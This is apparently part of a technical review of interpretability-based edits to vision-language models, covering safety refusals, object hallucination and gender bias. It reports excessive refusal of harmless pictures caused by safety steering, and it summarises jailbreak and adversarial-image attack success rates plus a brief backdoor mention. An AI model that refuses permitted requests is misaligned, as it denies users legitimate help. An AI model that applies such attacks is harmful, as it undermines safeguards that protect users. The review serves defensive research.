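Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.1V are natively multimodal, yet they also have many text neurons and few or no picture neurons. Adding a vision encoder to a finished text model therefore can't be the only cause of this imbalance.

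### How many directions refusals depend on

A behaviour can involve many neurons and still depend on few directions, as with the backdoor in LLaVA's projector. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the directions that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones, and subtracted the strongest of them from the activations in one layer. The table shows by how many points this lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with subtracting the same number of random directions.

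| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that about five directions capture text safety and that visual safety needs at least 50. In this model, removing five directions lowered refusals of text prompts by only 5 points, and removing more did not lower them further, so nearly all of text safety must depend on something else. The claim fits GLM better, where removing five directions lowered refusals by 48 points and removing 50 lowered them by 52.

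For pictures, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions, removing one chosen direction lowers refusals by 25 points, removing five by 22 and removing 50 by 28. Nearly all of the effect specific to the chosen directions therefore comes from the first one, and the later growth is about what removing random directions would produce. In three other Qwen models, the effect for pictures grew by 9 to 35 points between five and 50 directions, but Li and colleagues report no random comparison for those models. They also didn't measure the effect in any natively multimodal model.

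All these interventions were in the backbone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the encoder or the connector, so signs of harm in an image might already be spread over many directions when they reach the backbone.

### Correcting text and images separately and together

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared a correction for text, a correction for images and both together. Their method, CARE, collects activations from the most influential text tokens and image vectors, for harmful and for harmless inputs. For text and for images separately, it solves

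C_m u = λ C_b u

Here C_m and C_b are covariance matrices, which describe how the activations vary for harmful and harmless inputs, respectively. Along a direction u with a large λ, the activations vary much more for harmful inputs. CARE removes the 256 directions with the largest λ and adds back some of the activation that harmless inputs have along them. It applies both corrections by taking a weighted average of the two corrected activations. The image correction also acts inside the backbone and does not change the vision encoder.

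The table gives the ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent. For the last two columns, Fu and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 64 steps out of 255 to make the model produce either toxic text or answers to harmful requests.

| Correction | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Altered pictures, toxic text | Altered pictures, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| text only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
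| images only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| text and images | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

Leaving out the text correction raises the attack success rate on JailbreakV from 6.55 to 14.30 percent. Leaving out the image correction has the largest effect on the altered pictures that produce toxic text, raising the rate from 4.60 to 46.13 percent. Using random directions for the corrections leaves all four rates close to those of the uncorrected model.

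The interaction term for the two corrections is −1.5 points on JailbreakV, −0.8 on MM-SafetyBench and −4.1 on the pictures that produce toxic text. The two effects are therefore nearly additive on these three sets, unlike in the invented chain or two-route models. For the altered pictures with harmful requests, the interaction is −26.2 points. It must be negative because the separate reductions sum to 88.7 points, more than the original ASR of 73.2, and ASR cannot fall below zero.

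This is good evidence that the harmful behaviour doesn't depend on text directions or image directions alone. But a benchmark contains many attacks, and the totals would be the same if the text correction stopped some of them and the image correction stopped others. Averaging the two corrections also works surprisingly well, given that an average applies each only in part.

Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the effect of similar altered pictures on LLaVA by making its vision encoder more resistant to them. Researchers can therefore counter this type of attack either before the backbone or inside it.

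### Layers where safe and unsafe inputs separate

When Fu and colleagues also blocked a few layers at a time, the attack success rate rose most for layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision, so these layers normally help the model refuse. In LLaVA-OneVision, the activations for harmful and harmless inputs began to separate at layer 16 and were furthest apart at layer 17. Some of this separation may be unrelated to harm, because the harmful inputs came from JailbreakV and the harmless ones from MM-Vet, which differ in many other ways.

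The choice of layer matters less for the correction. In Qwen2.5-VL, the average ASR was 11.5 percent with CARE applied in the middle layers, 12.1 percent in the early layers and 13.8 percent in the late layers.

Sometimes neither the picture nor the question is harmful by itself. With a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is a safe question, but the same question with "beyond" is not. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) collected 57 pairs like this, which differ in one word, and 60 pairs with the same question and an edited picture, such as a different traffic signal. They asked three models whether each combination was safe. They then copied activations from the run on the safe version into the run on the unsafe one and calculated

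R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where P is the probability that the model answers "safe". R is 0 if copying changes nothing and 1 if it moves the probability all the way to its value for the safe version.

Copying activations changed the answer at the position of the changed word or the edited part of the picture in earlier layers, and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. Adding a direction averaged over other pairs at that last position also changed the answer, so part of this late activation is common to different pictures and questions.

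The result also points to a weakness in the search for picture neurons. Li and colleagues read each neuron's activation only at the last position, so their probe could miss neurons that detect harm at the positions of the image vectors. Zou and colleagues' probes also read only the last position. The layer where such a probe starts to work may be where the information arrives at that position, and earlier layers may have detected the harm.

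Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also trained a linear readout on the last position. It predicted the model's own answer, even when that answer was wrong, better than it predicted the correct label. The copying experiments used only pairs the model had judged correctly, and judging a situation unsafe is not the same as refusing to help with it.

### Writing a correction into the weights

CMRM, ShiftDC and CARE have to run every time the model does. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn a similar correction into a permanent edit of the backbone. In each layer, they subtract the average output during harmful answers from the average output during refusals, which gives a refusal direction v. They then edit the weights W of each attention head and MLP neuron:

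ΔW = λ · v̂k̂ᵀ, with k = Wᵀv

The hats mean that the vectors have length one. The edit changes a component's output only along v, and most strongly for inputs that already make the component write along v. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control how many components change and by how much. If both are 0.5, a component with g = 0.4 gets a λ of 0.6, one with g = −0.4 gets −0.6, and one with g = 0.2 does not change.

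On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this edit raised the average refusal rate against two kinds of text attack from 73.9 to 98.2 percent, while average accuracy on three text benchmarks fell from 76.6 to 76.0 percent. Adding the direction to the activations at run time raised the refusal rate to 85.4 percent at best. Sun and colleagues edited only the backbone and tested it without images. The edit might also work against attacks with images, since unlearning with text in LLaVA's backbone did, but they didn't test this.

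In the text-only models Sun and colleagues examined, the edits that improved safety were mostly in a few attention heads. This seems to conflict with other findings. Li and colleagues found most of their text neurons in the MLP layers, and Fu and colleagues found that bypassing MLP layers raised the ASR much more than disabling attention did. But the studies used different models and searched different sets of components. The best place to strengthen refusals also need not be where the model normally produces them, as research on editing facts has shown.

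### Using text directions on pictures

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether refusal directions computed from text also work on images. They averaged a model's activations on harmful text requests it refused, subtracted the average on harmless ones it accepted, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction d. Their method, MARS, pushes an activation h along d if the input's activation already points that way.

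For pictures, the difficulty is that safe and unsafe ones alike have a large component along d. D'Incà and colleagues remove what pictures have in common by subtracting μ, the average activation for randomly coloured images without any content. Their formulas then reduce to

h′ = h + r·d if (h − μ) · d > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

Here r is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of the two text averages. MARS uses this at one layer, selected using text data and the coloured images, and stops after the first word of the answer. The table shows the percentage of pictures that models refused to describe from ViSU, the collection Poppi and colleagues created for Safe-CLIP.

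| Model | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 |

The condition is the more informative part, because a strong enough push along d would make a model refuse almost anything. The condition selects mostly unsafe pictures, so the backbone represents harm in pictures partly along the same direction as harm in text. This fits with the effect of the text neurons on refusals of pictures and makes a completely separate visual mechanism less likely. The direction also worked on video. In a test with unsafe videos and harmless-looking questions, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8 to 88.2 percent, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent.

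The large component along d is compatible with the finding by Zou and colleagues that pictures move activations away from those of unsafe text. They compared each picture with its caption, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the component from zero. An activation can have a positive component along d and still be on the "accept" side of the midpoint between the two text averages. The studies also used different models.

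### Refusing harmless pictures

When μ was not subtracted, MARS made Molmo2 refuse to describe 99.2 percent of the safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9 percent. Poorer vision can't explain these refusals, because the encoder and projector had not changed and the backbone still received the same image vectors. The problem with Safe-CLIP, by contrast, is that it removes information about a picture before the backbone can use it.

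Even with the subtraction, MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, which would mean the model refuses questions it could still answer. The other four models kept their scores.

Instructions can cause the same problem. Zou and colleagues examined AdaShield, a method that adds a prompt telling the model to check the picture and the request carefully. In most layers, the prompt moved the activations of both safe and unsafe requests towards the unsafe side. The shift helps the model refuse harmful requests but also makes it refuse harmless ones.

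Unedited models also refuse some harmless requests. Li and colleagues asked harmless questions without a picture, with an unrelated harmless photo, and with an unrelated harmful picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5, 18.4 and 18.6 percent of them, respectively, so the presence of a picture mattered far more than its content. The content mattered more in Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 1.1, 8.8 and 24.8 percent.

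The mismatch between question and picture may cause many of these refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 17.7 percent of the harmless questions when they were paired with an unrelated harmless photo, but only 0.1 percent of D'Incà and colleagues' requests to describe safe pictures. Some of the answers that GPT-4o counted as refusals may only have pointed out that the photo was unrelated to the question.

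## Objects that are not in the image: a fault of seeing or of the language model

A VLM describing an image of a street with a taxi may also mention a truck that isn't there, which researchers call object hallucination. The robots that closed their grippers on air and carried on made a related mistake about events rather than objects.

A model may describe objects that are not in the image because the vision encoder blurs or confuses objects, so the backbone works from wrong information. That would be a reason to edit the encoder. Another possibility is that the encoder passes on the right information, but the backbone answers based on which objects usually appear together, such as taxis and trucks. In that case, there would be reason to edit the backbone.

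### Yes-or-no questions and captions

POPE, the most widely used test, consists of questions about whether a named object is in the picture, and the object is present in half of them. The random version uses absent objects chosen at random, the popular version uses absent objects that are common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Each version has 3,000 questions for each of three collections of pictures. Another test, CHAIR, measures the share of captions that mention at least one absent object and the share of all mentioned objects that are absent.

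POPE's accuracy falls both when a model answers "yes" about an absent object, which is a hallucination, and when it answers "no" about a present one, which is a miss. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on the random version of POPE with photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and reported an accuracy of 83.3 percent and an F1 score of 81.3. These figures imply that the model missed about 27 percent of the present objects and wrongly reported only about 6 percent of the absent ones, so roughly four in five of its errors were misses. On the adversarial version, it wrongly reported about 15 percent of the absent objects.

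### What CLIP detects when LLaVA is wrong

Ren and colleagues tested LLaVA's CLIP encoder alone on the questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. To judge whether an object was present, they compared CLIP's vector for the picture with its text vector for "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right on 83.0 percent of these questions. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

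That figure mostly reflects objects that LLaVA missed. CLIP's precision of 83.7 percent and recall of 98.3 percent imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of these questions, so answering "yes" every time would have scored almost as well. When LLaVA had reported an object that wasn't there, CLIP was right only about 15 percent of the time. The test is good evidence that CLIP detects many objects that LLaVA overlooks, but not that CLIP does better on hallucinations. Like SafeGround, the test also uses parts of CLIP that LLaVA doesn't use.

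Ren and colleagues also ran LLaVA with and without the picture. In one example, the picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model answers that there are seven whether or not it receives the picture. On POPE's random version with MSCOCO photographs, they measured how much the picture changed the model's output probabilities. The average KL divergence was 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the wrong answers were closer to the model's text-only output. This fits the language explanation, but poor vision could produce the same pattern, because the picture will change the answer very little if the encoder supplies little evidence about an object.

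### Subtracting the text-only answer

NoLan's correction runs the model twice and moves the logits further in the direction in which the picture moved them:

l = l_m + α(l_m − l_u)

Here l_m are the logits with the picture and l_u those from the text alone. Suppose the logit for "yes" is higher than the logit for "no" by 2 without the picture and by 1 with it, so the model would still answer "yes". With α = 1.5, the difference becomes 1 + 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, and the answer changes to "no".

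In the simpler version of the method, α is always 1. The other version sets

α = 0.8 · (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

where γ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. This makes the correction stronger when the picture has changed little, though the difference is small. At the average divergences for right and wrong answers, α is about 1.45 and 1.59.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions in percent.

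| POPE version | No correction | Fixed α | Variable α |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| popular | 81.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| adversarial | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

The correction removes a little under a quarter of the errors. With fixed α on the adversarial version, the share of absent objects hallucinated fell from about 15 to 10 percent, and the share of present objects missed fell from 27 to 24 percent. Of the three models tested, InstructBLIP gained the most, at 8.4 points.

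Some of this gain may be unrelated to language habits. Ren and colleagues sampled each answer according to its probability, so a model that assigned the right answer a higher probability still sometimes gave the wrong one. The correction also makes the probabilities more extreme, which reduces such errors. The gain also varied greatly with the test setup. With a question template from another study, the correction raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 64.9 to 86.7 percent.

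### Changing the encoder

If the backbone's habits caused most hallucinations, changing the encoder should make little difference. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built models with LLaVA's design and six different encoders, and tested them on VHBench-10, which has about 10,000 examples based on 2,000 pictures. Each example has an accurate caption and a copy to which GPT-4o-mini added a single error of one of ten types. A model fails if it assigns a higher probability to the false caption than to the accurate one.

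The table shows failure rates in percent for five of the ten types. VisionWeaver is their own method, which combines all six encoders.

| Type of error | CLIP | ConvNext | DINOv2 | Vary | VisionWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent object | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| colour | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.3 |
| counting | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| text in the picture | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
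| position in the picture | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 6.4 |

DINOv2 is good with colours and poor with text, while Vary is very poor with colours. Wang and colleagues attribute Vary's low error rate on text to its training on text recognition, but ConvNext does equally well on text. A language backbone can also pass some of these tests without using the picture, by choosing the more natural caption.

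The encoders differ on POPE too. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 backbone, accuracy was 87.7 percent with CLIP and 74.2 percent with Vary. The precision and recall figures imply that the Vary model wrongly reported 39 percent of the absent objects, compared with 6 percent for the CLIP model, but missed fewer of the present ones (13 percent compared with 19). The encoder can therefore change which kind of error a model tends to make, as well as how often it is wrong. However, Wang and colleagues retrained the projector and the backbone with each encoder, so these were not single-module edits.

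VisionWeaver uses CLIP's class token to decide how much weight w to give each of the other five encoders, and adds their patch features Z to CLIP's own:

V = V_CLIP + Σ wᵢZᵢ

This raised POPE accuracy to 89.5 percent. Simply adding the features of four encoders gave 89.6 percent, so the gain on this test seems to come from the extra visual information, not the weighting.

*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's average POPE accuracy was 82.2 percent with a CLIP encoder and 86.4 percent with SigLIP, a stronger encoder. The difference of about 4 points is similar to NoLan's gain.

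An error can also be present before the backbone has processed anything. In an example from *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA described benches that were not in the picture, and a linear probe had already detected a bench in the projector's output. The encoder itself might have learned which objects usually appear together, since CLIP is trained on whole scenes paired with captions. Errors based on such associations are therefore not necessarily a fault of the language model.

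### Sorting the errors one by one

For each of three models, Zhang sorted the first 200 errors on adversarial POPE questions by probable cause. The sorting depends on whether the wrong answer is the model's default, which is "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two, and on whether applying the model's output matrix to the activations of any middle layer gives the right answer.

Zhang calls an error a prior override if the wrong answer is the default. Other errors count as "encoded but disconnected" if a middle layer gives the right answer, and as perception failures if no middle layer does. The shares are in percent.

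| Model | Perception failure | Encoded but disconnected | Prior override |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 9 | 79 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50 | 8 | 42 |

The shares depend on which layers count as the middle. In another run with different middle layers, perception failures in InternVL3 fell from 50 to 28 percent and "encoded but disconnected" errors rose from 8 to 28 percent.

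The categories also make LLaVA and Qwen look more different than they are. LLaVA's 74 percent and nearly all of Qwen's 79 percent are the same kind of error, in which the object is in the image and a middle layer gives "yes", but the model answers "no". These errors fall into different categories only because the two models have different defaults.

Zhang found a "yes" in the middle layers for 95 to 100 percent of the wrong "no" answers, but a "no" there for fewer than 5 percent of the wrong "yes" answers. (The shares in the table imply higher figures for the second group, 14 percent in InternVL3 and 43 percent in Qwen.) This could mean that the backbone received evidence for the object but didn't use it. But the middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, which would make them appear to contain the right answer whenever the model wrongly answered "no".

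Zhang's activation replacement test used only examples with the opposite correct answer, which ruled out copying over the right answer but made the test weak. The results were mostly negative, except for one attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Replacing that head's output corrected 16 of 50 errors. As controls, Zhang replaced a different head in the same layer, which corrected none, and the head with the same number one layer earlier, which corrected three. Setting the layer 20 head's output to zero corrected five errors, and replacing it with random noise of the same size corrected seven. The effect clearly depends on the head, but much of it may come from disrupting the computation, since noise corrected nearly half as many errors.

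To check that the categories correspond to real differences inside the models, Zhang trained a classifier to predict them from 24 numbers, such as the highest logits in several layers. These numbers didn't include the two facts that define the categories. The classifier was right for 82.5 percent of the errors in LLaVA, 68.0 percent in Qwen and 79.7 percent in InternVL3. Always choosing the most common category would have been right for 74, 79 and 50 percent, so the classifier did worse than this rule in Qwen. In both Qwen and InternVL3, the model's answer alone predicted the category in more than 90 percent of cases.

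Different corrections worked for different categories. In LLaVA, adding the logits from a middle layer to the final ones corrected 122 of 142 "encoded but disconnected" errors and none of 51 prior overrides. Telling Qwen and InternVL3 to answer "yes" when in doubt corrected 50 of 247 prior overrides and only 2 of the 153 other errors. Both corrections push the model towards "yes", so they could hardly have corrected a wrong "yes". Zhang acknowledges that using one correction for every question doesn't raise overall accuracy.

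### Shifting the encoder, the backbone or both

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares an edit to the encoder, an edit to the backbone and both together, which none of the studies above does. Its method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), shifts activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

When Liu and colleagues added noise to a picture, about 15 percent of the encoder's features changed a lot. Noise alone increased hallucinations, but averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced them. To get the same benefit without running the encoder many times on each new picture, they took 50 example pictures and hid random patches of each. For each picture, they averaged the activations over 50 such copies and subtracted the activations for the full picture. The vision direction is the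 main direction of this difference across the examples. For the text direction, they paired each picture with an accurate caption and a version containing hallucinations, then subtracted the backbone's activations for the hallucinated caption from those for the accurate one. VTI adds the vision direction in every layer of the encoder and the text direction in every layer of the backbone.

The table gives CHAIR results for 500 pictures in percent.

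| Part shifted | LLaVA-1.5: captions with an absent object | LLaVA-1.5: absent objects among those mentioned | InstructBLIP: captions with an absent object | InstructBLIP: absent objects among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.0 | 15.2 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| encoder | 43.2 | 12.7 | 49.1 | 12.1 |
| backbone | 41.0 | 12.9 | 48.7 | 14.2 |
| both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 43.4 | 11.8 |

For the share of captions that mention an object not in the image, the interaction term is −2.6 points in LLaVA and +0.4 in InstructBLIP. With 500 pictures, neither is clearly different from zero, so the two shifts seem to contribute separately. The comparison isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues halved the strength of the encoder shift when they combined it with the other. LLaVA's captions also became about 8 percent shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

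On MMHal-Bench, a set of varied questions about pictures, shifting the encoder worked better for questions about attributes and comparisons, while shifting the backbone worked better for counting and for questions that wrongly assume an object is present. The benchmark has only about a dozen questions of each type, so this is weak evidence.

More recent methods mostly act inside the backbone. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, change how much attention the backbone pays to image vectors and to text. More attention to the image reduced hallucinations but shortened the answers, and more attention to the text did the opposite. Their method runs the model both ways and combines the results:

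log p = (1 + λ) log p_image − λ log p_text + constant

This has the same form as NoLan's correction, except that the run it subtracts still includes the picture.

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) criticises directions derived from random changes to a picture, such as VTI's vision direction. Hiding patches or adding noise alters much besides the tendency to hallucinate, so the direction mixes several effects. The paper instead proposes learning a change to the image vectors that makes hallucinations more likely and affects little else.

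### Editing the backbone's weights

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, edit the weights permanently, so the model needs no extra computation when it runs. They start with pairs of accurate and hallucinated descriptions of the same picture and record the backbone's activations for both in layers 16 to 32. From the activations for the hallucinated descriptions, they remove what the accurate ones can account for. The directions that remain form the hallucination subspace. In each layer, they select the 6,000 weight vectors w that align best with the subspace and replace each with

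w′ = Qw

where Q removes the part of w that lies in the subspace. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| captions with an absent object, percent | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| absent objects among those mentioned, percent | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| accuracy on adversarial POPE, percent | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| hallucination rate on AMBER, another captioning test, percent | 26.4 | 25.1 |
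| similarity to reference captions (BLEU) | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, scale of 10 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| accuracy on MMMU, percent | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| average score on MMHal-Bench, scale of 6 | 2.26 | 1.57 |

The edit helps a lot on CHAIR but little on POPE and AMBER. The CHAIR rate before the edit is much lower than in Liu and colleagues' experiment because Zhu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens instead of 512.

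Zhu and colleagues report that the edited model keeps 97.4 percent of its general ability. That number matches the ratio of LLaVA's two BLEU scores, which measure only how closely its captions resemble the reference captions. The scores on LLaVA-Bench and MMMU both rose, which is better evidence that the model kept its abilities. On MMHal-Bench, however, LLaVA's average score fell by almost a third, to the lowest of the five compared, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the highest.

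Most of the effect comes from a small part of the edit. Changing 1,000 weight vectors per layer lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object to 14.5 percent, and changing more than 5,000 brought no further improvement. The range of layers mattered more. Editing only layers 30 to 32 left the share at 20.1 percent, almost the same as without editing. Zhu and colleagues infer that hallucinations are concentrated in a limited set of weights. Their results show that editing such a set can suppress hallucinations, but the cause could still lie elsewhere.

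Zhu and colleagues' unedited model reached 88.0 percent on the random version of POPE, more than LLaVA reached with NoLan's correction. This is probably because they searched for the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. On the adversarial version, their unedited model reached 78.0 percent, well below NoLan's 83.8, so the way of choosing answers can't explain all of NoLan's gain.

### Different errors and different parts

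*Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) shows that an error can be reduced somewhere other than where it was caused. The study changed LLaVA to represent pictures with entries from a fixed list of 65,536 codes. In the changed model's captions, 52.5 percent of the objects mentioned were not in the picture, about five times the rate in VILA-U, which also uses such codes. Switching off one component lowered this to 42.7 percent while the model still used the image codes.

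The best place to edit also depends on what the model gets wrong. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced components involved in object hallucination in five models. Suppressing them reduced these errors by up to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The same components were also involved in errors about how objects relate to each other, but not in errors about attributes such as colour. According to *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), attribute errors depend mainly on the visual signal, which fits the large differences between encoders on colour in VHBench-10.

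Even errors about attributes have more than one source. The same study found that the language model's priors predicted how often models named a wrong colour, but not how often they named a wrong material. An edit to the encoder may therefore correct one wrong answer but not a similar one that came from the backbone.

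## Gender bias, and whether finding the responsible layer tells you where to edit

A vision-language model may call a female security guard "he" because its vision encoder passes on too little information about the person, or because its language backbone associates guards with men. To find out which, researchers have changed gender information in one part of a model at a time, but they have reached opposite conclusions. One group also tested whether the layers it had identified were good places to edit.

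### Removing gender from the picture or the text

*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) made the first comparison of whole modules, using GLIP. GLIP is an object detector that takes a picture and a list of object names and marks where the objects are. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module in which the two exchange information, but it doesn't generate text.

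They measured bias through false detections:

bias = Σ |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

The false positive rate (FPR) is how often GLIP reports an object that isn't in the picture. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, GLIP wrongly reported pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men. The bias score adds up the absolute differences between the FPRs for men and women across all kinds of object. It was 0.763 on PASCAL-SENTENCE and 1.434 on MSCOCO, where the researchers counted 66 kinds of object. Noise also raises the score, so comparing two random halves of the pictures of men still gave 0.341 on PASCAL-SENTENCE and 0.278 on MSCOCO.

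To remove gender information, Weng and colleagues masked the pixels that showed people, or replaced "man" and "woman" in the text with "person". They did this for the whole input, and also for the attention heads of one module alone. In the second case, those heads received their values from the altered input while the rest of GLIP processed the original. The table shows the percentage by which each change lowered the bias score. The last two rows show a repair they tried afterwards.

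| Change | MSCOCO | PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| people masked in the picture | 32.6 | 13.0 |
| gender words replaced in the text | 15.5 | 5.6 |
| people masked, for the fusion module's heads only | 18.1 | 10.8 |
| gender words replaced, for the fusion module's heads only | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| gender blurred in the image features | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| gender blurred in the text features | 7.8 | 1.2 |

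The picture matters about twice as much as the text in this test. But masking a person also removes clothes, posture and anything the person is holding, while the text edit changes one word. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that GLIP's text input, a bare list of names, probably made the text look less important.

They also rank the image encoder above the fusion module, but their numbers don't support this. Masking people for the image encoder's heads alone had about 53 percent of the effect of masking them in the input. On MSCOCO that would lower the bias by about 17 percent, slightly less than the 18.1 percent for the fusion module.

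Changing heads in both encoders reduced bias more than changing either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. The interaction is therefore negative, as in the invented chain model, but much weaker. Weng and colleagues conclude that the two encoders are biased in the same direction.

The repair uses a small face detector to find each face and a classifier to guess its gender. It then pastes in a stock face of the other gender and averages the image features of the two versions. For text, it swaps "man" and "woman" and averages in the same way. Averaging the image features lowered GLIP's detection score on MSCOCO only slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2.

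This shows that gender information from the image encoder contributes to the false detections, but not that the encoder itself learned to associate women with pets. The result would be the same if the encoder only encoded accurately that a picture shows a woman and the fusion module had learned the association.

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this repair made LLaVA, InstructBLIP and a third model, Shikra, more biased on all three of its datasets. On the face dataset FairFace, LLaVA's score fell from 0.97 to 0.54, where 1 is best. However, the score depends on whether the model names the person's gender correctly, and averaging in a face of the other gender is bound to make that harder, so the low scores may only mean that the averaging blurred gender as intended.

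### Changing one word of the prompt

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues studied individual layers in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. They used photos from MSCOCO and from FACET, which labels people by occupation and gender. They kept each photo the same and changed the gender in the question. For a photo of a female nurse, they asked the model "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then asked the same question with "male". The total effect is the change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" between the two questions.

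For each layer, they collected the activations A₀ from the question with the right gender and A₁ from the question with the wrong one. They then ran the wrong question again with a mixture in that layer:

A = αA₀ + (1 − α)A₁, with α = 0.4

The layer's effect is how much this changes the answer, and its share is that effect divided by the total effect. The table shows these shares on FACET as percentages, calculated from the published effects.

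| Model | First language layer | Middle language layer | Last language layer tested | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33 | 59 | 65 | 34–35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82 | 107 | 111 | 78–79 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77 | 95 | 96 | 44 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 2 | 48 | 33 | not reported |
| InternVL3.5 | 1 | 6 | 13 | not reported |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language layers are the most sensitive and that the architecture determines how sensitivity is distributed. For MiniCPM-V and InternVL3.5 they report results only for language layers, so those results can't show whether language layers are more sensitive than vision layers. On MSCOCO, the difference between the two in LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly disappears, with 27.5 percent for the last language layer and about 24 percent for the vision layers.

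The total effect isn't a good measure of bias either. If the photo shows a woman, a model should answer "yes" less often when the question is about a man. A large effect therefore mostly shows that the model can detect whether the picture shows a man or a woman. To measure bias, the researchers would have to compare, for example, how well the model recognises male nurses and female nurses.

### A vision effect with no change in the picture

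LLaVA's vision encoder doesn't receive the question, so when the photo stays the same, A₀ equals A₁ and every vision layer's share should be exactly zero.

It is practically zero in InstructBLIP, whose encoder doesn't receive the question either. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Q-Former, but any working test should give that result. The 34 to 35 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B needs explaining, and their definition of the replacement step doesn't explain it.

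The most likely explanation for the effect in LLaVA's vision layers is an error that affects all layers alike. The effect is nearly the same throughout the encoder, between −0.030 and −0.040 on FACET and −0.085 in every layer on MSCOCO. When measured as a difference between logits instead, it was −2.51 in every vision layer, although the total effect was only −0.89. Something other than the gender word must have differed between the runs. In another check, which summarised the activations differently, the vision layers had an effect of zero.

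If the same error affects the language figures, the first language layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B has almost no effect of its own, and the last layer's effect is about 30 percent instead of 65. Zhao and colleagues link the higher vision share in LLaVA-NeXT to its stronger encoder, but it could also come from a larger error of the same kind.

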